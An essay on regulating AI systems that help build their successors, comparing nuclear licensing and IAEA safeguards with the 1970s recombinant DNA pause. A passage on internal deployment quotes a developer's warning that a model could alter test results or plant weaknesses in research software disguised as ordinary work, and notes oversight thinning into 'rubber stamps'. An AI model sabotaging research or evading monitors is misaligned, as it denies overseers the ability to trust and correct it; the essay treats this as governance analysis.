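# Regulating AI that improves AI: precedents, enforcement and timing

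## What recursive self-improvement is, and what controlling it early would mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. For most of the field's history, people directed every step of AI development. Since about 2025, the companies that train frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) have given a growing share of this work to their existing models.

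Governments have some experience controlling research at an early stage. The US Congress put radioactive materials under federal control in 1946. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, made safety rules for recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists splice together from different organisms) a condition of its grants. A 1996 law began federal control of certain dangerous pathogens. Whether similar controls could work for recursive self-improvement (RSI) while people still direct the research depends first on what happens inside the loop in which AI improves AI.

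### One turn of the loop

A company that has just trained a model can use it to help build a better one. An engineer gives the model a goal, such as making the company's training code run faster without changing its results. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it, keeps the best version and tries again. It then runs experiments on small models to find out which changes to the training recipe help. It also writes or selects training data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems that a checking program has confirmed. The company trains the next model with the faster code, the better recipe and the new data. If the new model is better at these same tasks, the company uses it for the next round of improvements. This makes the process recursive, whereas using a model only to speed up payroll software is ordinary automation because it does not help build a better model.

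Each of these steps has a real counterpart. Anthropic gives every new Claude model the code-speed exercise as a standard test. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes the exercise as a miniature research loop and reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. The size of the gain depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so it is no guide to real training runs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that AI systems making or curating better training data for their successors is "plausibly already happening".

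According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, a system named A-Evolve-Training ran small-scale experiments that tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). It used earlier results to adjust later experiments, and after four rounds it had raised the model's test scores slightly. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubted that such experiments lead convincingly to full recursive self-improvement. He pointed out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that building an AI that does research on its own and develops its own training and hardware is far harder.

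That seems right about the distance still to cover, but it helps less in deciding when a rule should start to apply, because a loop can exist long before it is impressive. As the technology writer Huang notes, the loop "may be weak, partial, and heavily supervised", and what matters from then on is which parts of the research still need people and how quickly those parts shrink. The slowest part also limits how fast the whole loop can run. At Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code. Genewein and colleagues accept that growth could speed up with each round and that frictions could flatten it, and they regard the point at which those frictions take hold as unknown.

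### From assistance to full self-improvement

In the first of three distinct cases, AI assists researchers. Anthropic says its engineers worked this way between 2023 and 2025, asking a chatbot for short pieces of code, copying them into a text editor and deciding what to do with them.

In the second case, AI does most of the work under human direction. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when it assigned a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

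The third case is full RSI, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. Jack Clark of Anthropic described it this way: "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). People might still check the results, but the research would go on without them.

Early-stage RSI consists of assistance and human-directed automation. In this phase, AI does a growing share of AI research while people still direct and check the work. Controlling RSI early means acting during this phase.

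In late 2026 the leading companies were moving into the second case, with people still choosing the research goals. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement in the company's risk framework. Anthropic had written of full RSI in June that "we are not there yet", and Genewein and colleagues judge that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

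The line between the second and third cases is less clear than the definitions suggest. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they have no time to check what the agents did. Their company would still nominally have a person in charge of every project. A law that applied only to research without human involvement would therefore be easy to avoid, because a company could keep an employee just to approve the agents' work. Cao prefers to measure oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and grasp how serious it is, which is harder to fake but also harder to write into a statute.

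### Why the loop is an unusual thing to regulate

Much product regulation takes effect when a company puts a product on the market. RSI happens earlier, when developers use new models inside the company before releasing them (internal deployment). AI research is one of the first uses. Anthropic's chart of staff output marks separate dates for internal access to one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, and for its release. By the time outsiders can test a model, it may already have contributed to its successor.

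OpenAI followed the same order with GPT-6.2 Astra. Before widening the model's use in Codex, its programming tool, the company tested how the model behaved, strengthened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. So there are points inside a company where someone could check and intervene, though in this case OpenAI chose and carried out the checks itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, has a section on internal deployment, but the company published the card on 17 November, the day of the launch. The card calls Astra the first model with a High self-improvement rating that OpenAI is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached that level before.

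The other difficulty is that research on the next model looks like any other software work. The blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists tests behind the self-improvement rating, including one in which the model must write a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip. A company would want such a program anyway because faster calculation can make it cheaper to serve customers, but it can also make it cheaper to train a successor. An inspector who watched the model write the program could not tell its purpose from the code alone. OpenAI's card warns that a model could also alter test results or plant weaknesses in research software, and that such contributions "may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm".

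The tool is also an ordinary product. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported in November that a version of GPT-6.2 with the same High rating was available to paying ChatGPT users, who can use it to compare hotel offers. A government that restricted the tool would restrict the hotel comparisons too. To restrict only the research, it would have to define which use it was restricting and detect that use inside a private company.

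Anthropic argues that AI development would be harder to control than arms, because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and their inputs are general-purpose. Any rule would bind Anthropic, so it has an interest in the outcome of this debate. But the point about inputs doesn't depend on trusting the company, since chips, electricity and programmers all have many other uses.

### Collingridge's dilemma

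The case for acting early faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To prevent harm from a technology, people must know the harm is coming while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that they seldom do. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time people discover the bad effects, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that it is extremely difficult to control.

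According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up. Much of the important activity in RSI comes before deployment, so the public may stay ignorant of its effects for longer than usual. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that early consequences are sometimes known, but only to those closely involved in the development. For RSI, those people are mainly the staff of a few companies. Part of the ignorance therefore exists because few people hold the information, and a government can change that without waiting for the technology to mature.

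The other half of the dilemma is also visible, as companies reorganise their work around the models and customers build on them, which makes any later restriction more expensive. The facts can also change while legislators are still drafting. In July 2026 OpenAI rated none of its GPT-5.6 models High for self-improvement, but four months later it was selling a model with that rating. The regulatory window, the time in which a government could still adopt a rule and the rule would still work, might open late and close early.

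The tendency Collingridge described has exceptions, though. In 1946 people already knew what an atomic bomb does, before there was a civilian nuclear industry. Collingridge also saw hope for control. He advised decision-makers who don't know a technology's effects to prefer decisions that they can recognise as mistakes and easily reverse. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite the dilemma far more readily than they engage with the rest of his work, which includes this advice. For RSI, it would favour rules that a regulator can tighten or drop as evidence comes in.

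### Four kinds of rule

Under licensing, an activity requires permission from an authority, which can attach conditions or withdraw the permission. The applicant has to show that the work is safe enough. For RSI, a developer might need a licence to use any of its models above a certain capability in its own research. The authority would need to know what to demand, and Collingridge expected that knowledge to be missing.

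A prohibition forbids an act outright, either permanently or for a set time. One temporary form is a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Prohibitions need clear terms. Anthropic says a pause in AI development must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and a ban on any part of the self-improvement loop must do the same.

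Reporting duties leave the activity lawful but require whoever does it to tell the authority. They don't stop anything by themselves, but they give the authority information it might otherwise lack and are easy to reverse, so they fit the early phase best. A reporting duty could, for example, require a developer to disclose a model's self-improvement rating before using the model for research, whereas OpenAI published its card on launch day.

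A government can require recipients of its research funding to follow certain rules. This can work quickly and without new criminal law, but it affects only those who want the money. Frontier AI developers mostly don't need research grants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), for example, put OpenAI's valuation in its latest funding round at $1.25 trillion. Conditions on government purchases would probably have more effect than conditions on grants.

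### Six questions for any regime

A regime for plutonium and a regime for AI research have little in common on the surface. Six questions make them comparable.

- What does the regime control? It could be a material, a machine, an act or an organisation. For RSI the candidates include the chips, the trained model, the research work and the company itself.
- Can anyone count it? An inspector can weigh uranium. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, rejects the popular comparison between RSI and a nuclear chain reaction on this ground: neutrons exist physically, while intelligence is only a measure. Even small gains are laborious to establish. To confirm that a new chess program is about 1% better than the old one takes more than 10,000 games.
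- Who holds it? A few known holders are easier to supervise than thousands of unknown ones. A handful of companies train frontier models, but a model is also a set of files, and a thief who copied them could run it elsewhere.
- Who inspects? The inspector may be a state official, an outside specialist or the holder's own employee. Each needs access and enough skill to understand what they see.
- What is the penalty? It has to outweigh the gain from cheating, and with RSI the gain could be very large. As Anthropic notes, whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead.
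- What has the regime missed? Lost material, unregistered holders and experiments that fell outside a definition reveal more about how a regime works than its text does. Rules for RSI are too new to have much of a record of this kind, while the older regimes have decades of it.

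## Radioactive materials since 1946: licences, accounts and inspections

On 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States made fissionable material a government monopoly. Fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, has atoms that can split and release energy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a programme of "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". According to the summary in the U.S. Code (2009), one section of the Act covered production, prohibited acts and the ownership of production plants. Companies could run those plants as contractors but could not own the material they produced.

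By 1954 Congress wanted companies to build nuclear power stations. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let them own and run reactors under licence, but its section 52 kept all plutonium and enriched uranium, which the Act called "special nuclear material", in government ownership, including the fuel inside private reactors. Congress ended this arrangement in 1964. Under a note in the U.S. Code, private ownership did not reduce the Commission's power to regulate the material. In 1974 Congress replaced the Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which only regulates.

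Congress began with its strictest rule and loosened it in steps as an industry grew. It could start that strictly because no private company owned plutonium in 1946. Companies already own frontier models, and a legislature that copied the 1946 Act would have to take those models away from them, so the licences of 1954 are a more realistic precedent for AI.

### From application to inspection

American law sorts radioactive material into three classes. Source material is unenriched uranium and thorium. Special nuclear material can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Byproduct material is mostly material that becomes radioactive when special nuclear material is made or used, but the U.S. Code also includes the waste left after extracting uranium or thorium from ore. Byproduct material cannot cause a nuclear explosion, but it can injure or kill people who come close to it. It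 is also by far the most widespread of the dangerous materials, because hospitals use it to treat cancer and factories use it to find flaws in welds.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* has separate provisions for commercial reactors, medical uses and the individual operators of a plant, and it allows licences to be suspended in a war or national emergency. The NRC can transfer its authority over certain materials to a state by agreement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*. In 2007 the NRC administered about 4,400 of the country's roughly 22,000 materials licences, and 34 "agreement states" administered the rest.

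A building firm needs one of these licences to buy a soil moisture gauge, because a standard gauge contains small amounts of americium-241 and caesium-137. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), Senate testimony from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the application process. The firm writes to the NRC or its state, listing the gauges it intends to buy and naming a radiation safety officer, an employee trained to handle the material. An examiner checks that the firm exists and has a plausible use for the gauges, then telephones with corrections. For example, the examiner might ask the firm to promise to return the gauges to its office between jobs. The licence lists the permitted materials and sets a maximum quantity. The firm shows it to a supplier to buy the gauges. The regulator can then inspect the firm and penalise it for breaking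 the licence's conditions.

The rules get stricter as the quantity rises. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) sets out the five categories used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times. Amounts in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to do lasting harm. For americium-241, category 3 starts at 1.6 curies (a unit of radioactivity) and category 2 at 16. Applicants for a category 1 or 2 quantity must satisfy the regulator about their security measures before they get a licence, a review that category 3 applicants do not have to pass.

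### How international safeguards work

A national licence does not stop a government that wants a bomb. To guard against that, countries rely on the IAEA, which they founded in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody used it to make weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The agency calls its checks safeguards and defines the steps in detail in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*.

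A government must declare a new plant to the IAEA, giving preliminary information as soon as it decides to build and further details during design and construction. The declaration covers the plant's layout, the form and quantity of the material, and how the material will move through the building. The IAEA compares the declaration with the actual plant and divides the plant into zones, each with fixed points for measuring what enters and leaves.

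The operator then keeps accounts for every zone, much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. At the end of each period, someone measures what is there and works out the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a zone starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the measured stock is 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. That doesn't prove theft, because some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's technical advisory office, points out that all the material may still be present.

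An operator who wanted to cheat could also falsify the accounts, borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Seals and cameras make this harder. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened a container since the last inspection, so inspectors needn't measure its contents again. Cameras record storage pools and doorways between visits, and inspectors review the footage.

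Finally, inspectors go to the plant. They compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count items, measure some of them and send samples to a laboratory. Counting works well for fuel assemblies, which an inspector can identify one by one. Powders and liquids are much harder to check because the inspector has to rely on measurements of volume and concentration. Each year the IAEA reports its conclusions about each country.

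### How much material, and how quickly

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA works with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses.

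The IAEA's significant quantities are also not minimum amounts for a bomb, as Moore (2025) stresses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. The choice of number therefore depends partly on budgets. An advisory group proposed the IAEA's original goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Rough numbers allowed the regime to start work, but half a century later they have proved hard to revise.

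The IAEA also has to find a diversion soon enough for other countries to react. It calls this timely detection, and bases the timing on how long a government would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | IAEA's estimate of conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
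| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates assume that the government has already built and tested everything else, and they leave out transport and final assembly. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable* gives the IAEA's detection goal as one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor. The agency could meet that goal and still arrive after the metal parts were finished. An inspectorate for AI research would need a similar estimate of how long a developer would take to build a better model through forbidden use of an existing one.

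### Measurement error at a large plant

The accounts become less useful as plants grow. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, an illustrative figure not taken from any real plant. The uncertainty over the year is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. To reduce it to one significant quantity, the plant would need an error of 0.1%.

With an uncertainty of 80 kg, inspectors could also miss losses well above 80 kg. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and the IAEA wants to catch 95% of diversions while falsely accusing an honest operator only 5% of the time. The missing amount would then have to reach about 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 260 kg.

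Closing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so the monthly uncertainty is 6.7 kg, just under one significant quantity. But an operator who removed two-thirds of a kilogram every month would have 8 kg after a year, though each removal would be only a tenth of the monthly uncertainty. Adding up the months helps only if the errors are independent, in which case they partly cancel and the yearly uncertainty falls to about 23 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument reads slightly low every time, the errors add up and the yearly uncertainty is 80 kg again.

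Real assessments also show that accounting alone is not enough at industrial scale, even for a metal that inspectors can weigh. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment found that conventional accounting could not assure the detection of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at a reprocessing plant (one that separates plutonium from used fuel) handling much more than 100 tons of fuel. It added that this finding understates the whole system, because cameras, seals and design checks rule out some ways of stealing plutonium and make others less likely, but it could not say how much these measures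 add.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The worst failure involved facilities that Iraq had never declared, which more accurate measurements at its declared sites would not have revealed. After the Gulf War of 1991, the world learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear research, partly close to the sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting. In 1992 the IAEA also found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

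Until then, the agency's members had in practice asked it to check that known plants were not secretly serving a weapons programme. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that looking for unknown plants was probably more important than making small improvements to checks on known ones, and considerably harder. The IAEA is not an intelligence service and depends heavily on what governments choose to tell it.

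In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of how to check that a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of the resulting measures fell within the agency's existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that a country can sign on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. A country that signs it must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, which ordinary safeguards leave out. It must also report exports of certain equipment and of materials such as reactor-grade graphite and heavy water, which contain no uranium but help to make plutonium. Inspectors get access to more places and can test samples from the surroundings for traces of undeclared work.

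With this wider information, the IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999, for one country. According to an IAEA leaflet from about 2021, 136 countries had a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The rest had not accepted the extra checks, and a government planning a secret programme would have reason to refuse them.

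After Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, it took six years to produce the Model Additional Protocol, which strengthened inspections, and countries then had to adopt it one by one. The IAEA already had inspectors, legal agreements and decades of practice in 1991. A new regime for AI would have none of these when it first encountered an undeclared programme.

### Goiânia and the tracking of sources

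Safeguards against bombs barely cover the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories, which have also caused harm. In September 1987 two scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia removed part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and sold it to a scrap dealer. It contained caesium-137 that glowed blue in the dark, and people shared pieces of it with friends and relatives. Four people died. The clinic's owners had a licence to possess the source, but they had moved out and left the machine behind without telling the licensing authority, and nobody was keeping track of where it was.

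American tracking came much later, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 raised fears of a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. In September 2003 the United States and other countries endorsed an IAEA code of conduct for sources in categories 1 to 3. The National Source Tracking System followed in January 2009. It records the serial number, radioactivity and address of each category 1 and 2 source of the kinds most attractive for a dirty bomb. Anyone who makes, ships, receives, dismantles or disposes of such a source must report the event by the close of the next business day. The system holds the last known owner and location of every source it covers, but doesn't track sources while they are in transit.

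Since May 2013, sellers have been able to use a second system, the License Verification System, to check whether a buyer's licence for category 1 or 2 material is genuine. The tracking system does not cover category 3 sources, and the verification system covers only some category 3 licences.

### Three undercover tests

GAO has tested these controls by trying to get around them. In the first test, which Kutz and colleagues reported in 2007, investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC and received a licence in the post about four weeks later. The investigators altered the licence to raise the amount of radioactive material it permitted, and two suppliers agreed to sell them machines containing, in total, a category 3 quantity. The other company applied to an agreement state. The examiner there said she would visit the premises before granting a licence,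 and the investigators withdrew the application because they had no premises. The NRC suspended its licensing programme while it worked out what to change.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a harder test. Investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented an empty space for each and applied for licences for quantities just below the category 2 limit. They did not try to make the spaces look like working businesses. In two cases, officials grew suspicious during the site visit and the company got no licence. In the third, an official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of the business, and the company got its licence. GAO then got sellers to commit to selling it amounts that added up to a category 2 quantity. In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants, and GAO considers its recommendation for this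 change carried out.

In the test that GAO published in 2022, investigators forged licences instead of applying for them, and used the forgeries to buy a category 3 quantity from two vendors. They confirmed that the right packages had arrived and sent them back unopened. The results show that the NRC strengthened the examination of applicants but left a gap at the point of sale. They don't show that the controls got worse, because this test examined purchases and the earlier ones mainly examined licensing.

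Sellers still do not have to confirm category 3 licences with the regulator, a check GAO recommended in 2016. NRC staff advised against it in 2017, but by the end of 2021 the agency had changed its position and begun work on a rule to require it. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on whether to propose the rule, so it did not proceed, and GAO had recorded no further action as of March 2026.

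Part of the disagreement between GAO and the NRC is about what counts as harm. The five categories rank sources by how badly they can injure someone who handles them, and category 3 is the lowest category considered dangerous. GAO also counts evacuation, decontamination and lost business, and by that measure a single category 3 source in a dirty bomb could cost billions of dollars. In 2024 GAO noted that the NRC had still not accounted for such costs in its regulations and had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012.

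The tests suggest that visits by officials could help regulate AI, but that thresholds could be easy to evade. Of the five fictitious companies that applied for a licence, one got it without facing a visit. Officials visited the other four or said they would, and three of those four did not get a licence, though this is a very small sample. A buyer could easily stay under the thresholds by collecting several small amounts, which the system treated as unrelated. A limit on AI research that applied to each project separately would have the same weakness.

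### The six questions

Nuclear regulators can manage the number of holders, but only with a great deal of administration. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch. The international precedent is less favourable, because safeguards cover all civilian nuclear material in most countries without nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty decide which facilities to offer for inspection. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the IAEA's conclusions about these five states for 2024 concerned only "selected facilities". The five include the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are.

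The inspectors are public employees with technical training, and there have never been enough of them. From 1985 the IAEA worked for years under a policy of no real budget growth while its tasks multiplied, and in a leaflet from about 2021 it still described its funding as behind demand. The IAEA also needs a government's permission to inspect, and if refused, it can only refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose binding demands and ultimately authorise force, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto such action. Penalties within a country are much more dependable because a regulator can revoke a licence without anyone else's consent.

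The regime missed Iraq's secret sites and the Goiânia source, neither of which was in anyone's working records. It can also miss theft by insiders. In April 2019 police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace and who, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall. The theft would have been possible even if his employer's licence had been in perfect order. The NRC counts 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990.

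AI differs most from nuclear material in what a regime would control and whether anyone can count it. Nuclear controls work because the material is scarce and stays in one place until someone moves it. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant, the plant has 8 kg less, and in principle the accounts will show the loss. A trained model's weights (its learned parameters) are files, which a thief can copy without removing the originals, so comparing opening and closing stocks would not reveal the theft. The advanced chips used to train models are a closer counterpart to fissile material, because they are physical objects that someone has to make and ship.

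Research ideas are harder to account for than nuclear material, because two laboratories can have the same idea independently and nobody can return one. The 1946 Act made much nuclear knowledge secret instead of accounting for it. Secrecy would be difficult to impose on companies that already employ thousands of researchers. The Additional Protocol requires governments to report research and development on enrichment, reactors and the reprocessing of fuel, but its definition leaves out "theoretical or basic scientific research". Much of what an AI system contributes to its successor could fall under that description.

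## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1983: a research pause that became funding rules

Nuclear regulators control a scarce material and leave most basic research alone. In the 1970s, by contrast, American biologists and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted laboratory experiments with recombinant DNA before anyone had put the technique to practical use or shown that it could do harm. A government that wanted to control AI research early would be in much the same position.

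### Why biologists were worried

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their chromosome. A biologist can cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog, in the same way, and mix the two. Some of the loops then close with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist puts them back into bacteria, and whenever a bacterium divides, both daughter cells receive a copy. The foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, in a cell that has thousands of its own, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), an account by an NIH official. But one gene can be enough to make the bacterium produce a foreign protein, such as insulin.

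The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a spliced gene made *E. coli* resistant to antibiotics or able to produce a toxin, and the bacteria escaped the laboratory, the gene might spread and be impossible to retrieve. Biologists also worried about spreading genes from viruses that cause cancer. In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, proposed putting DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. He dropped the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him in 1971 to talk him out of it, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission.

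### The pause of 1974

By June 1973 biologists were splicing DNA routinely enough that its possible risks came up at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings. A majority of attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote to the Academy's president that scientists might eventually create "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They suggested a study committee, and the Academy asked Berg to lead it.

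On 26 July 1974 the committee published its answer, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). In it, eleven biologists asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that such bacteria did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for caution with other animal DNA. It also asked for an NIH advisory committee, NIH guidelines and an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile experiments.

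Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, though, so a violation could have gone unnoticed. It helped that the pause covered only two types of experiment, not the whole field, and lasted only about seven months, until the international meeting. The signatories also included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose 1973 work had opened the field, so some of the people best able to break the pause had publicly agreed to it.

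### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg's organising committee invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. The 16 reporters among them agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* describes a debate between scientists who wanted no rules and others who thought the possible dangers called for restrictions.

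Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead behind barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the barriers to the estimated risk of each experiment. Protection was to be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. The scientists expected the first estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive", and thought many of the hazards might turn out smaller than suspected. This approach is close to Collingridge's later advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse.

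The participants agreed to put off experiments that still seemed too dangerous for any available laboratory. These included work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

A technical idea that came out of the meeting made agreement easier. Biologists could breed weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, so an escape would matter much less. Berg and colleagues thought this could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". It let the sceptics go back to work and gave the worried scientists a safeguard that did not depend on everyone being careful. Without it, the conference might well have had to choose between extending the pause and letting research resume despite the risk.

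### How the NIH Guidelines worked

Within a day of the Asilomar conference ending, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met and adopted its draft statement as interim rules. The permanent Guidelines did not come out until 23 June 1976. They replaced the scientists' Asilomar recommendations and set stricter conditions for research, according to a government abstract of *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

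A researcher first had to look up what kind of experiment he or she was planning. For each permitted kind, the Guidelines gave a minimum level of physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the room. Talbot describes four levels:

| Level | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Also safety cabinets for certain operations |
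| P3 | Also an inward flow of air through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets for all experiments, which scientists reach into through glove ports, and further barriers around them |

The Guidelines also set a minimum level of biological containment, which limits what the organisms can do if they get out. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, with certain approved plasmids or bacterial viruses. For EK2 and EK3, biologists weakened the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut, and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to submit data on how well the bacteria survived to the NIH, and the advisory committee had to approve the new strain.

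The researcher's university had to have a biosafety committee to oversee the work. Most universities already had one for other hazards. Some experiments also needed NIH approval, and the Guidelines prohibited others, including the deliberate release into the environment of any organism with recombinant DNA.

### Funding as the sanction

The NIH funded research but had no general power to regulate it. The Guidelines bound its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, as the NIH (1976) announced on the day of publication. Other federal agencies that funded such work soon adopted the same rules. By 1980 the Guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for it, even if someone else, such as a private sponsor, paid for the experiment. A company that took no federal money could still ignore them.

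Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy raised this gap with President Ford within weeks. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend the Guidelines to industry, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year. Cook-Deegan writes that in March people assumed a law would pass and were arguing about what it would say. More than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

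Talbot attributes the bills' failure to "great disagreement" over their provisions. Timing probably mattered too, because the case for a law weakened while Congress argued about its terms. From the middle of 1977 scientists were reporting that the hazard was smaller than they had feared, and in 1978 the NIH was preparing to loosen the rules that the bills would have made compulsory.

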